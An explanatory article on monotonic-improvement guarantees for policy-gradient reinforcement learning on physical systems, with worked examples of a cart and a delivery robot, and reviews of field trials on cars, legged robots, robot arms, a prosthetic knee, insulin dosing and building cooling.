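# Guarantees that policy-gradient learning never gets worse, for robots and other physical systems

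## How policy-gradient learning works and how it can make a controller worse

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores better. Policy-gradient methods do this by starting from a controller with adjustable numbers, estimating from trials which small change in those numbers would raise the average score fastest, and making that change. *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) notes that these methods suit robots because they can handle continuous sensor readings and motor commands, and because the engineer decides beforehand what form the controller may take. However, an update can leave the controller worse than it was, and the robot has to run the worse controller before anyone finds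 out. This matters far more on a robot than in a video game. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose updates so that average performance never falls during training, a requirement they call monotonic improvement.

### States, actions and the basic update

A simple example is a motorised cart on a short rail that has to return to a mark in the middle. Its *state*, s, is its offset from the mark in decimetres. Its *action*, a, is the push it gives itself, measured by how far the push moves it. After each push it receives a *reward*, which in this example is minus the square of the remaining distance, so a cart that ends 2 decimetres off gets −4 and one that lands on the mark gets 0. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and a *trial* is one run of the policy from start to finish.

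Most tasks take many actions per trial, and later rewards are usually reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in a trial counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its full value. The discounted sum of a trial's rewards is its *return*. The average return over all the trials a policy could produce is its *expected return*, J, which the learner tries to increase.

The policy is random so that learning can compare the effects of different pushes from the same place. For motors the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, which draws each action from a bell curve around a mean that depends on the state. Here the cart's mean push is −(1 − θ)s, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 decimetres. The parameter θ is the fraction of the offset s that the mean push leaves uncorrected. The mean push cancels the offset exactly at θ = 0 and is zero at θ = 1, where only the random variation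 moves the cart.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each trial is one push, and an operator starts the cart on the mark half the time and 2 decimetres to the right the other half. After the push the cart sits at θs plus the jitter, so J(θ) = −½ · 4θ² − σ² = −2θ² − 0.25. The last term comes from the jitter and is the same for every θ, so we can drop it and use J = −2θ². Papini and colleagues test their method on a closely related task, with ten pushes per trial and γ = 0.9.

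The learner does not know this formula. It has only trials, and the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, uses them as follows.

1. Run N trials with the current policy. N is the *batch size*.
2. For each trial, work out which way θ would have to move to make the actions in that trial more likely, and multiply this by the trial's return. The average of the N products is the estimated gradient, ĝ.
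3. Move the parameter, θ ← θ + αĝ, where α is the *step size*, and start again.

For the cart, the quantity in the second step is (a − mean push) · s/σ². Suppose θ = 1 and N = 4. Two trials start on the mark, where s = 0, and contribute nothing. The third starts at 2 decimetres and draws a push of 0.5 towards the mark, so the cart ends at 1.5 with a return of −2.25. The direction is −0.5 · 2/0.25 = −4, and multiplying it by the return gives +9. The fourth also starts at 2 but draws a push of 0.5 away from the mark, so it ends at 2.5 with a return of −6.25 and contributes −6.25 · 4 = −25. The average of the four is (9 − 25)/4 = −4. The true gradient of −2θ² at θ = 1 is also −4, so the estimate from this batch is exact. The negative gradient means that θ should fall, so the cart should push harder towards the mark.

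### How an update backfires

With a step size of 0.25, the update takes θ from 1 to 1 − 0.25 · 4 = 0. The cart then cancels its offset, and J rises from −2 to its best value, 0. With a step size of 0.6, the same gradient takes θ to 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and J falls from −2 to −3.92. The cart then pushes 2.4 times as far as it should, so if it starts 2 decimetres to the right of the mark, it ends on average 2.8 decimetres to the left. If the rail has an end stop 2.5 decimetres from the mark on either side, the cart hits one in about 73% of the trials that start off the mark, compared with about 16% before the update, when it only jittered in place.

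The gradient was correct, but it gives the slope only at one point, not how far that slope continues. The *smoothness constant*, L, is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, and it is 4 for this curve. Any step size below 0.5 (2/L) improves the cart, and 0.25 (1/L) is the best. On a real robot the curve is unknown, and the proofs of improvement depend on finding an upper bound for L without it.

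Bad luck in the trials can also make the policy worse. Suppose both of the off-mark trials had drawn the push towards the mark. The estimate would then be (9 + 9)/4 = +4.5, which has the wrong sign, because the returns are negative and the algorithm moves away from whatever it sampled. Even a cautious step size of α = 0.05 would move θ to 1.225 and lower J to about −3. Subtracting the policy's average return, −2.25, from each return before multiplying helps, and this batch then gives 0 instead of +4.5. (Papers call the subtracted constant a baseline, which is unrelated to the baseline policy discussed below.) Larger batches also help, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The gradient also shrinks as the policy improves. At θ = 0.1 it is only −0.4, so an error that was harmless at θ = 1 can reverse the direction of the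 update. A learner with a fixed batch size is therefore most likely to update in the wrong direction when its policy is already good.

### Policy oscillation

If the cart's step size is exactly 0.5, θ jumps from 1 to −1 and back forever. J stays at −2 while the behaviour alternates between doing nothing and overshooting to the far side. At 0.6 the swings grow, and the successive values of J are −2, −3.92, −7.68 and −15.06. Performance that swings like this during learning instead of climbing is called *policy oscillation*. Papini and colleagues regard it as the central safety problem of learning on a real system, because a good final policy does not undo what the intermediate ones did.

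The term comes from approximate policy iteration, a related family of methods that estimate how valuable each action is and then switch completely to the actions that look best. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, these methods can cycle among several policies, which can be very damaging because nothing guarantees that any policy in the cycle is good. This can happen even in problems with only two states.

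Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, tied this to the size of the step. As the step size goes to infinity, a step along the so-called natural gradient becomes an outright switch to the best-looking actions. Sham Kakade had already proved this for a single update, and Wagner extended it to whole sequences of updates. In one of the paper's examples, two decision points look identical to the learner, and the only reward comes from going left at the first and right at the second. A policy that always goes the same way never collects it. The best available policy goes left with probability one half and collects the reward a quarter of the time, but a learner that makes only outright switches repeatedly jumps past this policy. Wagner called this "sustained overshooting", and the cart has the same problem at step size 0.5.

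Overshooting does not explain every collapse. In the video game Tetris, a standard test at the time, some methods improved quickly and then deteriorated badly. Wagner's experiments pointed mostly to numerical instability in the calculations, rather than to oscillation, the explanation given in the literature.

### Cliffs in the return of neural-network policies

The cart's curve is a single smooth hill. Neural-network policies have thousands of parameters or more, and their expected return can vary much less smoothly. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) followed the estimated gradient outward from many points in training, on standard benchmarks that included simulated walking and hopping robots. In almost every task, they found some points from which the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply.

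They then checked whether these cliffs hurt learning. They ran two algorithms for a few gradient steps from 12 cliff points and 12 ordinary ones, and measured the return over 1,000 trials before and after. With A2C, which has no built-in limit on how far the policy moves, the return fell by 0.3% to 8.5% at the cliff points under all eight settings they tried, and rose at the ordinary points under seven of the eight. With PPO, a widely used method that discourages large changes to the policy, the return never changed by more than 0.4% in either direction. This is some evidence for limiting updates, but PPO also hardly improved the return at the ordinary points, where A2C raised it by as much as 4.4%, which weakens that evidence. They had also raised some step sizes to reach the cliffs, so the results show that cliffs can do damage but not how often they do.

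The cliffs seem to lie along the policy gradient, the direction in which the learner moves. Sullivan and colleagues saw returns change much faster in that direction than in random ones. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a reason: the gradients of PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, tend to lie in the few directions where the quantity they directly optimise curves most, though that quantity is only a stand-in for the return. This is a problem for robots because the direction of fastest improvement is also one in which a step slightly too long does the most harm.

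PPO restricts its updates, but this does not make them reliable. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this effect for PPO by applying many alternative single updates to the same policy, each computed from a different random sample of the training data. The standard deviation of the resulting returns was 106 for a simulated four-legged robot, 234 for a hopper and 799 for a two-legged walker. Their best remedy reduced the walker's figure to 196 but raised that of a fourth robot, a running "half-cheetah", from 265 to 413. Such adjustments may help on one robot and hurt on another, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

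Sometimes a policy cannot recover from a bad update. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained policies to bid in a simulated auction where any bid below a threshold earned nothing. With one algorithm and a step size of only 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. An update had pushed the bids below the threshold, where nearly every trial returned zero. In REINFORCE, a batch of zero returns produces a gradient estimate of zero. A robot that earned reward only when it grasped an object would face the same risk.

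Kumar and colleagues also point out that a tiny step size does not ensure a small update, because the distance the parameters move is the step size times the length of the gradient. When they capped that distance, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run, but some runs of the other algorithm, which relies on a learned estimate of future reward, still collapsed. However, moving the parameters the same distance can change the behaviour a little or a great deal, depending on their current values. A *trust region* deals with this more directly by limiting the change in the policy's choice of actions.

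In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) argue that for some tasks the return can be so jagged that it has no gradient to estimate. Any guarantee therefore needs conditions that rule such cases out. Papini and colleagues rely on the policy's randomness, which smooths the return enough for L to exist when rewards are bounded. The upper bound they can compute for L grows as σ shrinks, so their method takes smaller steps when the policy is less random. That can be overcautious, as with the cart, whose curve bends by the same amount whatever σ is.

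### Three different promises

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and a proof of one is easy to mistake for a proof of another. One of them is monotonic improvement, which means that each new policy has an expected return at least as high as the previous one, J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ).

A baseline guarantee compares every policy with one fixed reference, usually an existing controller that people already trust. If the trusted controller scores 10, then successive policies scoring 10, 18, 11 and 19 all keep this promise, even though the drop from 18 to 11 breaks monotonic improvement. A learner that starts from the trusted controller and improves monotonically satisfies the baseline guarantee automatically. Papini and colleagues also describe a compromise, the milestone constraint, under which no policy may fall below a chosen fraction of the best score so far. At a fraction of 0.9, once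 a policy has scored 18 nothing may score under 16.2. (The formula assumes positive returns. For the cart, whose returns are all negative, one would first add a constant to the rewards.)

A cost limit applies to danger, which the designer measures separately from the reward. For example, the designer might count how often the cart strikes the end stop and require the average count to stay under a ceiling. An update that raises the return from 10 to 18 and doubles the collisions satisfies monotonic improvement and the baseline guarantee, but may well break the cost limit. A learner can also stay within the cost limit throughout training while its return goes up and down.

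### What "never worse" leaves open

Papini and colleagues argue that monotonic improvement can serve as a safety rule because, if the first policy is safe and no later policy is worse, all of them are safe. The first condition is hard to meet. A learner that begins with random parameters on a heavy robot arm has no safe policy to start from, and improving its return from −100 to −99 satisfies the guarantee even if the arm keeps hitting the table.

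The other condition is that the reward accounts for every danger, which Papini and colleagues explicitly assume. The cart violates this condition because its reward measures only distance. At θ = 1 it jitters in place, and a hand resting on the rail is in little danger. At θ = 0 it shoots 2 decimetres to the mark in one push. Moving from θ = 1 to θ = 0 raises J from −2 to 0, the best possible update, but makes the cart more dangerous.

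Even when the reward penalises danger, the guarantee covers only the average score. Suppose one policy always scores 10, and another scores 12 in 99% of trials and −100 in the remaining 1%, when it hits something. The second averages 0.99 · 12 − 0.01 · 100 = 10.88, so switching to it counts as monotonic improvement, even though it has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 trials. The collision penalty would have to exceed 188 to bring the average below 10, and few people have a considered view on whether a broken gripper should score −100 or −200. García and Fernández (2015) note in their survey of safe reinforcement learning that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily prevent rare, very bad outcomes. Some researchers therefore change the objective, for example by penalising variance or planning for the worst case.

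The policy's randomness adds to the gap between the average and the single trial. A Gaussian policy puts no limit on its actions. The cart's push lands more than three standard deviations from its mean (1.5 decimetres) about 27 times in 10,000, and J can improve even when these pushes occur. Once the learner must estimate its gradient from trials, the guarantee also becomes statistical, and holds except with a *failure probability* δ that the user chooses.

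### Learning in simulation and learning on the machine

How much this matters depends on where the trials take place. In a simulator, a bad update only wastes computing time. The cart can hit the end stop ten thousand times, and only the policy that engineers finally load onto the real cart has to be safe. They then need to know whether a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe on the real cart, and a guarantee about the course of training gives little help with that. All the collapses and cliffs described above happened in simulation.

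When learning runs on the physical machine, every intermediate policy controls it. The learner needs N trials under each new policy before it can compute the next update, so one bad update leads to a whole batch of bad trials unless someone intervenes. Papini and colleagues restrict their guarantee to this setting, which arises when no reliable simulator exists and learning has to happen, or at least finish, on the real system. Researchers call the problem of learning there without doing damage *safe exploration*.

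Many projects train in simulation first and finish on the robot. Monotonic improvement can then apply to the second stage, starting from the simulation-trained policy's score on the robot. The guarantee assumes that this first policy is already safe on the real machine.

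## Reports of trial-and-error learning on real machines and with people

Several teams have let a program learn on a real machine, sometimes one worn by a person, without proof that each new policy would be at least as good as the last. Their reports cover a car, walking robots, robot arms, a motorised knee and the cooling plants of large buildings. This section also includes a hospital trial of insulin dosing, in which the policy was learned before the trial. Instead of using policy gradients, some of the programs estimate how good each action is and take the one that looks best, as in approximate policy iteration. The dangers are much the same with either method, because a half-trained policy acts on a machine that can break or a person who can get hurt.

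### A car whose driver ended the trials

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues gave a neural network with random starting parameters control of a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car that weighs 500 kg. The network used images from one camera to keep the car in lane along 250 metres of private road. A safety driver sat in the car and took over when the car left the lane and could not recover. The automation switched off if the driver touched the brake, throttle or steering, or used the emergency stop. A trial also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The network was rewarded for the distance the car covered before the driver took over.

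In one version, the learner worked directly from the camera images. It needed 35 training trials, which took 37 minutes and covered 299 metres. In the test that followed, the driver had to take over once. In the other version, a second network compressed the images first, and after 11 trials in 15 minutes the car drove the whole road without help. Driving straight ahead led to 11 takeovers, so the road did require steering. Training trials averaged about 9 metres in the first version and 18 metres in the second, and one ended roughly every minute. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, so it is unclear how often a run failed.

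Much of the hazard came from random disturbances that the team added to the steering and speed commands because the car, like the cart, needed some variation to learn from. Large disturbances took the car into more varied situations, but the driver could anticipate small ones more easily, so the team had to balance information against the driver's comfort. After each trial the driver also had to steer back to the middle of the lane, because software cannot put a real car back where it started.

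The driver's takeovers kept the car on the road and also gave it information to learn from. Kendall and colleagues point out the drawback that the driver takes over less often as the car improves, so the learner gets less information.

### Falls, wear and resets

A robot that falls over may break something and may not be able to get up. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, worked with Minitaur, a four-legged robot 60 cm long that weighs about 7 kg. An earlier team had taught a robot to walk in two hours, but people had to step in hundreds of times during a single run, for example to carry it back to its starting place.

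Ha and colleagues trained one policy to walk forwards and another to walk backwards, and always ran the one that led towards the middle of a 5-by-2-metre area. Both policies learned to walk on flat ground within 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no help, and in the third a person had to free the robot from a corner twice. Learning took 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets, mostly because these areas were smaller. These counts exclude falls after which the robot stood up by itself using a hand-designed routine. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

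Because falls can damage the motors, the team set tilt limits for the robot's body of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The learner received a penalty for exceeding them, and the size of the penalty adjusted automatically during training. In simulation, where falls do no damage, the robot fell about 40 times while learning, compared with more than 100 times without the limits. A fixed penalty of exactly the right size led to even fewer falls, but finding that size can take many complete training runs, which is impractical on a real robot.

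Exploration wears out a robot even when the robot stays upright. Random actions make the motors jerk, so Ha and colleagues filtered out changes in the commands above 5 Hz. They also hung the power and data cables from a swinging rod 2.5 metres above the floor, because the robot often got tangled in them.

Learning has since become much faster, so robots spend less time at risk. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), four-legged robots learned to walk on grass, loose ground and forest trails in about 20 minutes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a safe policy could take over from the learning one. In 45 minutes of learning a more efficient gait and 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together, the robot never fell. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. The researchers expected that the robot would have damaged itself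 without the safe policy, but they did not test this on the hardware.

Humanoids are harder to train on real hardware, partly because every fall requires a reset and wears down the robot, as *STRIDE* (2026) notes. In simulation, its method reduced falls during training by 81% compared with a version that lacked two of its components. Teams that train humanoids on hardware support them heavily. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds the humanoid upright over a treadmill, senses how hard the humanoid pulls, and gradually lowers itself until it bears almost no weight. If the humanoid leans too far or the force spikes, the arm lifts it up to start again. *SafeFall* (2025) assumes that falls will happen, and its program predicts them and moves the robot so that it lands with less damage.

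### Robot arms with a person at the controls

A robot arm bolted to a table can jam a plug into a socket or hit something nearby. A common precaution is HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the arm and uses a hand controller to correct it when something goes wrong. The corrections then become training data.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes when operators had to intervene. Sometimes the arm's movements shrank until it hovered around one spot. Sometimes the program misjudged the value of its actions and kept moving the arm away from the object. In other cases the program was exploring normally, but an obstacle was in the way. Even without these problems, the arm could get stuck near its target.

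The team then replaced the operator with fixed rules. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from a recorded demonstration, the program steers it back to within 5 mm. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program backs it off and replays part of the demonstration. The interventions stop once the policy completes a trial with few of them. With these rules, the arm learned to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes and then succeeded in 50 of 50 tests, compared with 20 of 50 for a learner that had 20 demonstrations but no interventions. With a power plug, the success counts were 50 and 0. The rules therefore help with learning as well as safety. However, they depend on the demonstration having avoided every obstacle, so they would not protect a person who reached into the workspace afterwards.

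Other teams keep a person involved but try to reduce the work. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator stepped in only when failure was imminent but still avoidable, such as when a gripper began to open while out of line with the plate. The operator controlled 15–20% of the steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested an automated helper on five tasks with a real arm, and people intervened 57% less than with HIL-SERL. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person override everything as an outer safety layer.

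A falling intervention rate is not a reliable sign that a robot is becoming safer, because people do not intervene only when there is danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's own in only 52–70% of corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. It describes a protocol for operators, which includes completing the first three to five trials by hand, but acknowledges that nobody can follow it strictly. One operator supervised all of the online training, so another person might have got different results. Liu, Yu and colleagues add that operators tire and react at varying speeds.

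Human interventions also complicate claims about expected return. If a person supplies a fifth of the actions, the returns during training depend on both the person and the policy. To measure the policy alone, the team has to run it without help, which is the risk the operator was there to prevent.

### Learning while a person wears the machine

When a program tunes a prosthetic leg, the wearer is part of the system it controls. Prosthetists currently adjust a powered knee by watching the user walk and changing its settings, which can take hours. *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that learns to make these adjustments, with the aim of shortening the process while keeping the user safe.

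Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, tried this program on a prosthetic knee already on the market. Three volunteers without amputations wore it on an adapter and walked up and down a 5-metre walkway in an overhead safety harness. Every six strides the program adjusted four settings, each by at most 15% of its range, to bring the knee's movement closer to a target. The team had chosen the target from angles they considered safe for walking. In all four trials the knee came close enough to its target, after 8 to 18 adjustments and 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking.

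Progress was uneven. One volunteer stumbled in both of his trials, after two or three adjustments, and the score dropped sharply before recovering at the next step. Nobody fell, and the harness never had to catch anyone. These stumbles are little evidence of how dangerous policy updates are, because the program updated its policy only after every 12 adjustments, and three of the four trials, including both of this volunteer's, ended before the first update. The trials also cannot show whether the adjustments caused the stumbles. The policy came from a fourth volunteer, who did most of the exploration for the others by walking on a treadmill through 150 random adjustments.

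Users also alter how they walk as they get used to a device, and may care more about stability than effort when the ground looks risky. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why programs that search for a single best setting have not beaten generic settings for prosthesis users, although similar programs have reduced the effort of walking with powered exoskeletons. Such changes are also a problem for monotonic improvement. If the wearer's response changes between batches of trials, the same policy can have a different expected return in each, and a comparison between two policies may partly reflect the change in the wearer.

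### Insulin doses that a doctor could refuse

Letting a learning program try dangerously large insulin doses on patients would be unethical. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, therefore confined the trial and error to a model of how blood glucose responds to insulin, which they built from the hospital records of 12,981 patients. They trained a policy on the model and the records, partly by policy gradient, and used a second training objective to keep its doses close to those that doctors had chosen. Before any patient received a dose on the policy's advice, specialists compared its recommendations with doctors' decisions on past cases.

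The team then ran a trial with 16 hospital patients, each for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and could reject them, but accepted 90.2%. The trial excluded patients with acute complications or planned surgery, and all participants ate standard meals. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

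The trial had no control group, however, and patients on a ward with regular meals and close attention might have improved anyway. When planning the trial, the team expected insulin adjustment by doctors to lower blood glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L, and they found the same improvement with the program. The trial supports the claim that doctors can use the program safely under supervision, but not that it does better than doctors alone.

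The reward also shows how an average score can hide a danger. The policy received the lowest possible score, −1, for any reading below 3.9 mmol/L, so a mild dip to 3.8 scored the same as a drop to 2.0, which met the trial's definition of severe hypoglycaemia. Any extra protection against severe lows had to come from the doctor's review and the training on doctors' doses.

### Cooling plants, where mistakes are slower

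A learner has more room for error with building equipment, because temperatures change slowly and operators can usually correct them. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller chose new settings every five minutes and retrained every day on all its recorded data, so the real plants effectively ran a new policy each day.

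The team gave the program 59 limits on its actions, which it could never break, and 24 limits on measurements such as temperatures, which it had to predict. The building's own control system checked each command and could change it or switch back to the ordinary controller. The limits were hard to write down because facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw one but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permitted action. The learned and ordinary controllers sometimes broke the limits on measurements, at similar rates, partly because the team had set some limits too tightly.

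This report has the best comparison of them all. The learned and ordinary controllers alternated daily for three months. The team discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The figures are also averages over months, so a newly trained policy could have done worse than the previous one on some days.

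Caution also limited learning here, because a safe controller that always does the same thing in the same situation produces little data about the alternatives. The ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so its records repeated many of the same actions. Networks trained on those records often learned to ignore the actions, because the weather and the building's state predicted energy use well enough. Luo and colleagues found data from the learned controller far more useful because that controller had tried a wider range of settings.

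The plant also changed. Dirt built up in the equipment until someone cleaned it, and temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. As with the prosthesis wearers, a later policy might score differently because its surroundings had changed.

### Training in simulation and what it leaves unsolved

Because of these difficulties, many teams do most of the learning in simulation. For legged robots, the standard approach is to train in thousands of simulated environments at once and then move the finished policy to the real machine. A simulator can put a fallen robot back on its feet instantly. Simulation also helps teams that intend to learn on hardware. Kendall and colleagues used it to choose their learner's settings, including its step size, before training with a person in the car.

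Moving the policy to the real machine is the difficult part, because friction, motor delays and soft ground differ from their simulated versions, and a policy may exploit an error in the simulator. The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies such properties during training so that the policy learns to handle all of them. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this may not be enough where safety is critical and that it provides no theoretical guarantee. The real machine may also lie outside the range of variations. In *AGILE* (2026), a humanoid dance policy trained with a standard recipe failed to transfer even to simulation. It worked on the robot only after the researchers added more randomisation and a term that suppressed rapid motor oscillations.

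Some systems have no good simulator. Luo and colleagues had none for their cooling plants, and Ha and colleagues chose the mattress and doormats partly because they are hard to simulate. The glucose model in the insulin study had an average error of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L, which is large compared with the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

Researchers still prefer simulation even when their methods have guarantees. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limits during training, but they trained their humanoid and drone policies in simulation.

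### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Published reports probably make learning on hardware look safer than it is, because researchers usually write up the system that worked. A team whose robot broke in the first hour may repair it, change the method and report only the later runs. Nobody keeps a register of attempts, so readers can't tell how many failed for each one that succeeded. Reports also count different things, such as manual resets, takeovers or severe medical events, so their results are hard to combine.

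Even when a team reports everything, small samples leave the risks uncertain. Nobody fell in the four trials with the prosthetic knee, but if each trial had carried a 50% risk of a fall, there would still have been a 6% chance of seeing none. By the usual 95% standard, four trials without a fall rule out only risks above about 53% per trial. For severe hypoglycaemia in the 16 insulin patients, the corresponding limit is about 17%. The true risks may be far lower, but the samples are too small to show that.

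Most of the reports also lack a comparison with no learning, or with a different learner under the same precautions. When a harness, a safety driver and a speed limit are all in place, any of them may be the reason nobody was injured.

The reports give the weakest evidence on whether each update improved the policy. Most teams tested only the final policy carefully, and measured the earlier ones through noisy training trials, often with a person intervening. If an update reduced a robot's success rate from 90% to 80%, engineers would need about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, Kendall and colleagues trained their car in at most 35 trials.

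## Proofs that one update improves the policy when values are known exactly

Checking each update by experiment would take hundreds of trials per policy, so researchers have tried to prove in advance that an update cannot lower the expected return. The simplest proofs assume that the learner knows exactly how good every action is under its current policy. No robot has this knowledge, but the proofs establish how much, if there were no measurement error, a policy could change without lowering the expected return. Researchers developed TRPO, and later PPO, from these proofs.

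### The performance difference identity

For a policy π, the *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage averages to zero over π's own choices in every state.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the old policy's advantages are enough to express the gain of any new policy π′:

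J(π′) − J(π) = average over trials of π′ of [A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

The proof uses the fact that the advantage of the action at step t is the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When we multiply each of these expressions by γᵗ and add them up, every value except V(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The sum is the return of the trial minus V(s₀). Over trials of π′, the return averages J(π′) and V(s₀) averages J(π), because both policies start from the same states, so the sum averages J(π′) − J(π).

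Suppose a delivery robot starts each trial at a junction, where it takes either a long corridor or a short cut. The corridor earns a reward of 1. The short cut leads to a doorway, where driving through slowly earns 2 and driving fast hits the frame and earns −8. Rewards are not discounted. The current policy takes the short cut in 10% of trials and always drives through the doorway slowly, so its expected reward is J = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.1. At the junction, the short cut has an advantage of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 and the corridor has an advantage of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. At the doorway, driving fast has an advantage of −8 − 2 = −10.

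One neural network usually controls the robot in every state, so an update that makes it more likely to take the short cut at the junction may also make it more likely to drive fast at the doorway. Suppose the new policy takes the short cut in 90% of trials and drives fast on 20% of its visits to the doorway. Its average advantage is 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.8 at the junction and 0.2 · (−10) = −2 at the doorway. Since it reaches the doorway in 90% of trials, the identity gives a change of 0.8 − 0.9 · 2 = −1.0, which matches the fall in J from 1.1 to 0.1.

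### The states a new policy will visit

The learner cannot apply the identity directly, because it does not know how often the new policy will visit each state. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) notes that computing this for every candidate policy takes a great deal of computation. On a robot without a good simulator, the learner would have to run the candidate to find out, which is the risk the proof was supposed to remove.

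The learner does know which states the old policy visits. Using those instead gives the *surrogate gain*, G, which is the new policy's average advantage in each state, weighted by how often the old policy goes there. For the delivery robot, G = 0.8 − 0.1 · 2 = +0.6, although the true change is −1.0. The old policy seldom went to the doorway, so G gives little weight to what the new policy does there.

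The surrogate is accurate for small changes to the policy. If the robot moves only a fraction w of the way to the bolder policy, it takes the short cut with probability 0.1 + 0.8w and drives fast with probability 0.2w. The surrogate gain is then 0.6w, and the true gain is 0.6w − 1.6w². At w = 0.1 the surrogate gain is 0.060 and the true gain is 0.044, and any positive w below 0.375 improves the policy. The error shrinks with the square of w because it arises only when the robot takes the short cut where it previously would not have and then also drives fast. A penalty that grows with the square of the change can therefore bound the error, and the bounds below use such penalties.

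### Conservative and safe policy iteration

The *greedy* policy picks the action with the largest advantage in every state. Switching fully to it cannot make performance worse if the learner knows the advantages exactly and can choose the action separately in each state. The new policy's average advantage is then at least zero in every state, so it does not matter which states it visits. This guarantee fails when the advantages are approximate, and approximate policy iteration can oscillate.

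Kakade and Langford's algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes in only a little of the greedy policy. In each state the learner follows it with probability w and otherwise acts as before. We can picture a weighted coin toss before every action. Until the coin first picks the greedy policy, the trial is indistinguishable from one under the old policy, so the surrogate has the right states. The chance that this has happened before step t is 1 − (1 − w)ᵗ, which is small when w is small. Adding up the possible error over all steps gives

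J(new) − J(old) ≥ G − 2εγw²/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the greedy policy has in any state. G itself grows in proportion to w, so if the greedy policy has a positive average advantage over the states the old policy visits, a small enough w always gives an improvement.

The same reasoning works for any target policy. For the delivery robot's two steps, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.6w − 4w². The guaranteed gain is largest at w = 0.075, where it is 0.0225 and the true gain is 0.036. Kakade and Langford report that in some two-state problems the true gain exactly equals the bound before a small simplification made in the formula above, so a better bound needs more information about the task.

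The resulting steps are tiny. Kakade and Langford scale returns by 1 − γ, so rewards between 0 and R give returns between 0 and R. If the greedy policy has an average advantage of 𝔸 over the visited states, then setting w = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the learner follows the greedy policy in one action out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

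Kakade and Langford's guarantee also requires that the learner can start trials from a chosen spread of states, because it learns nothing about important states that its policy never reaches. In one of their examples, a chain of 50 states, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. This requirement is awkward for robots, since someone would have to put the robot in the chosen states. The guaranteed improvement is in the average return from those states, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that the return from the ordinary starting states may not improve at every update.

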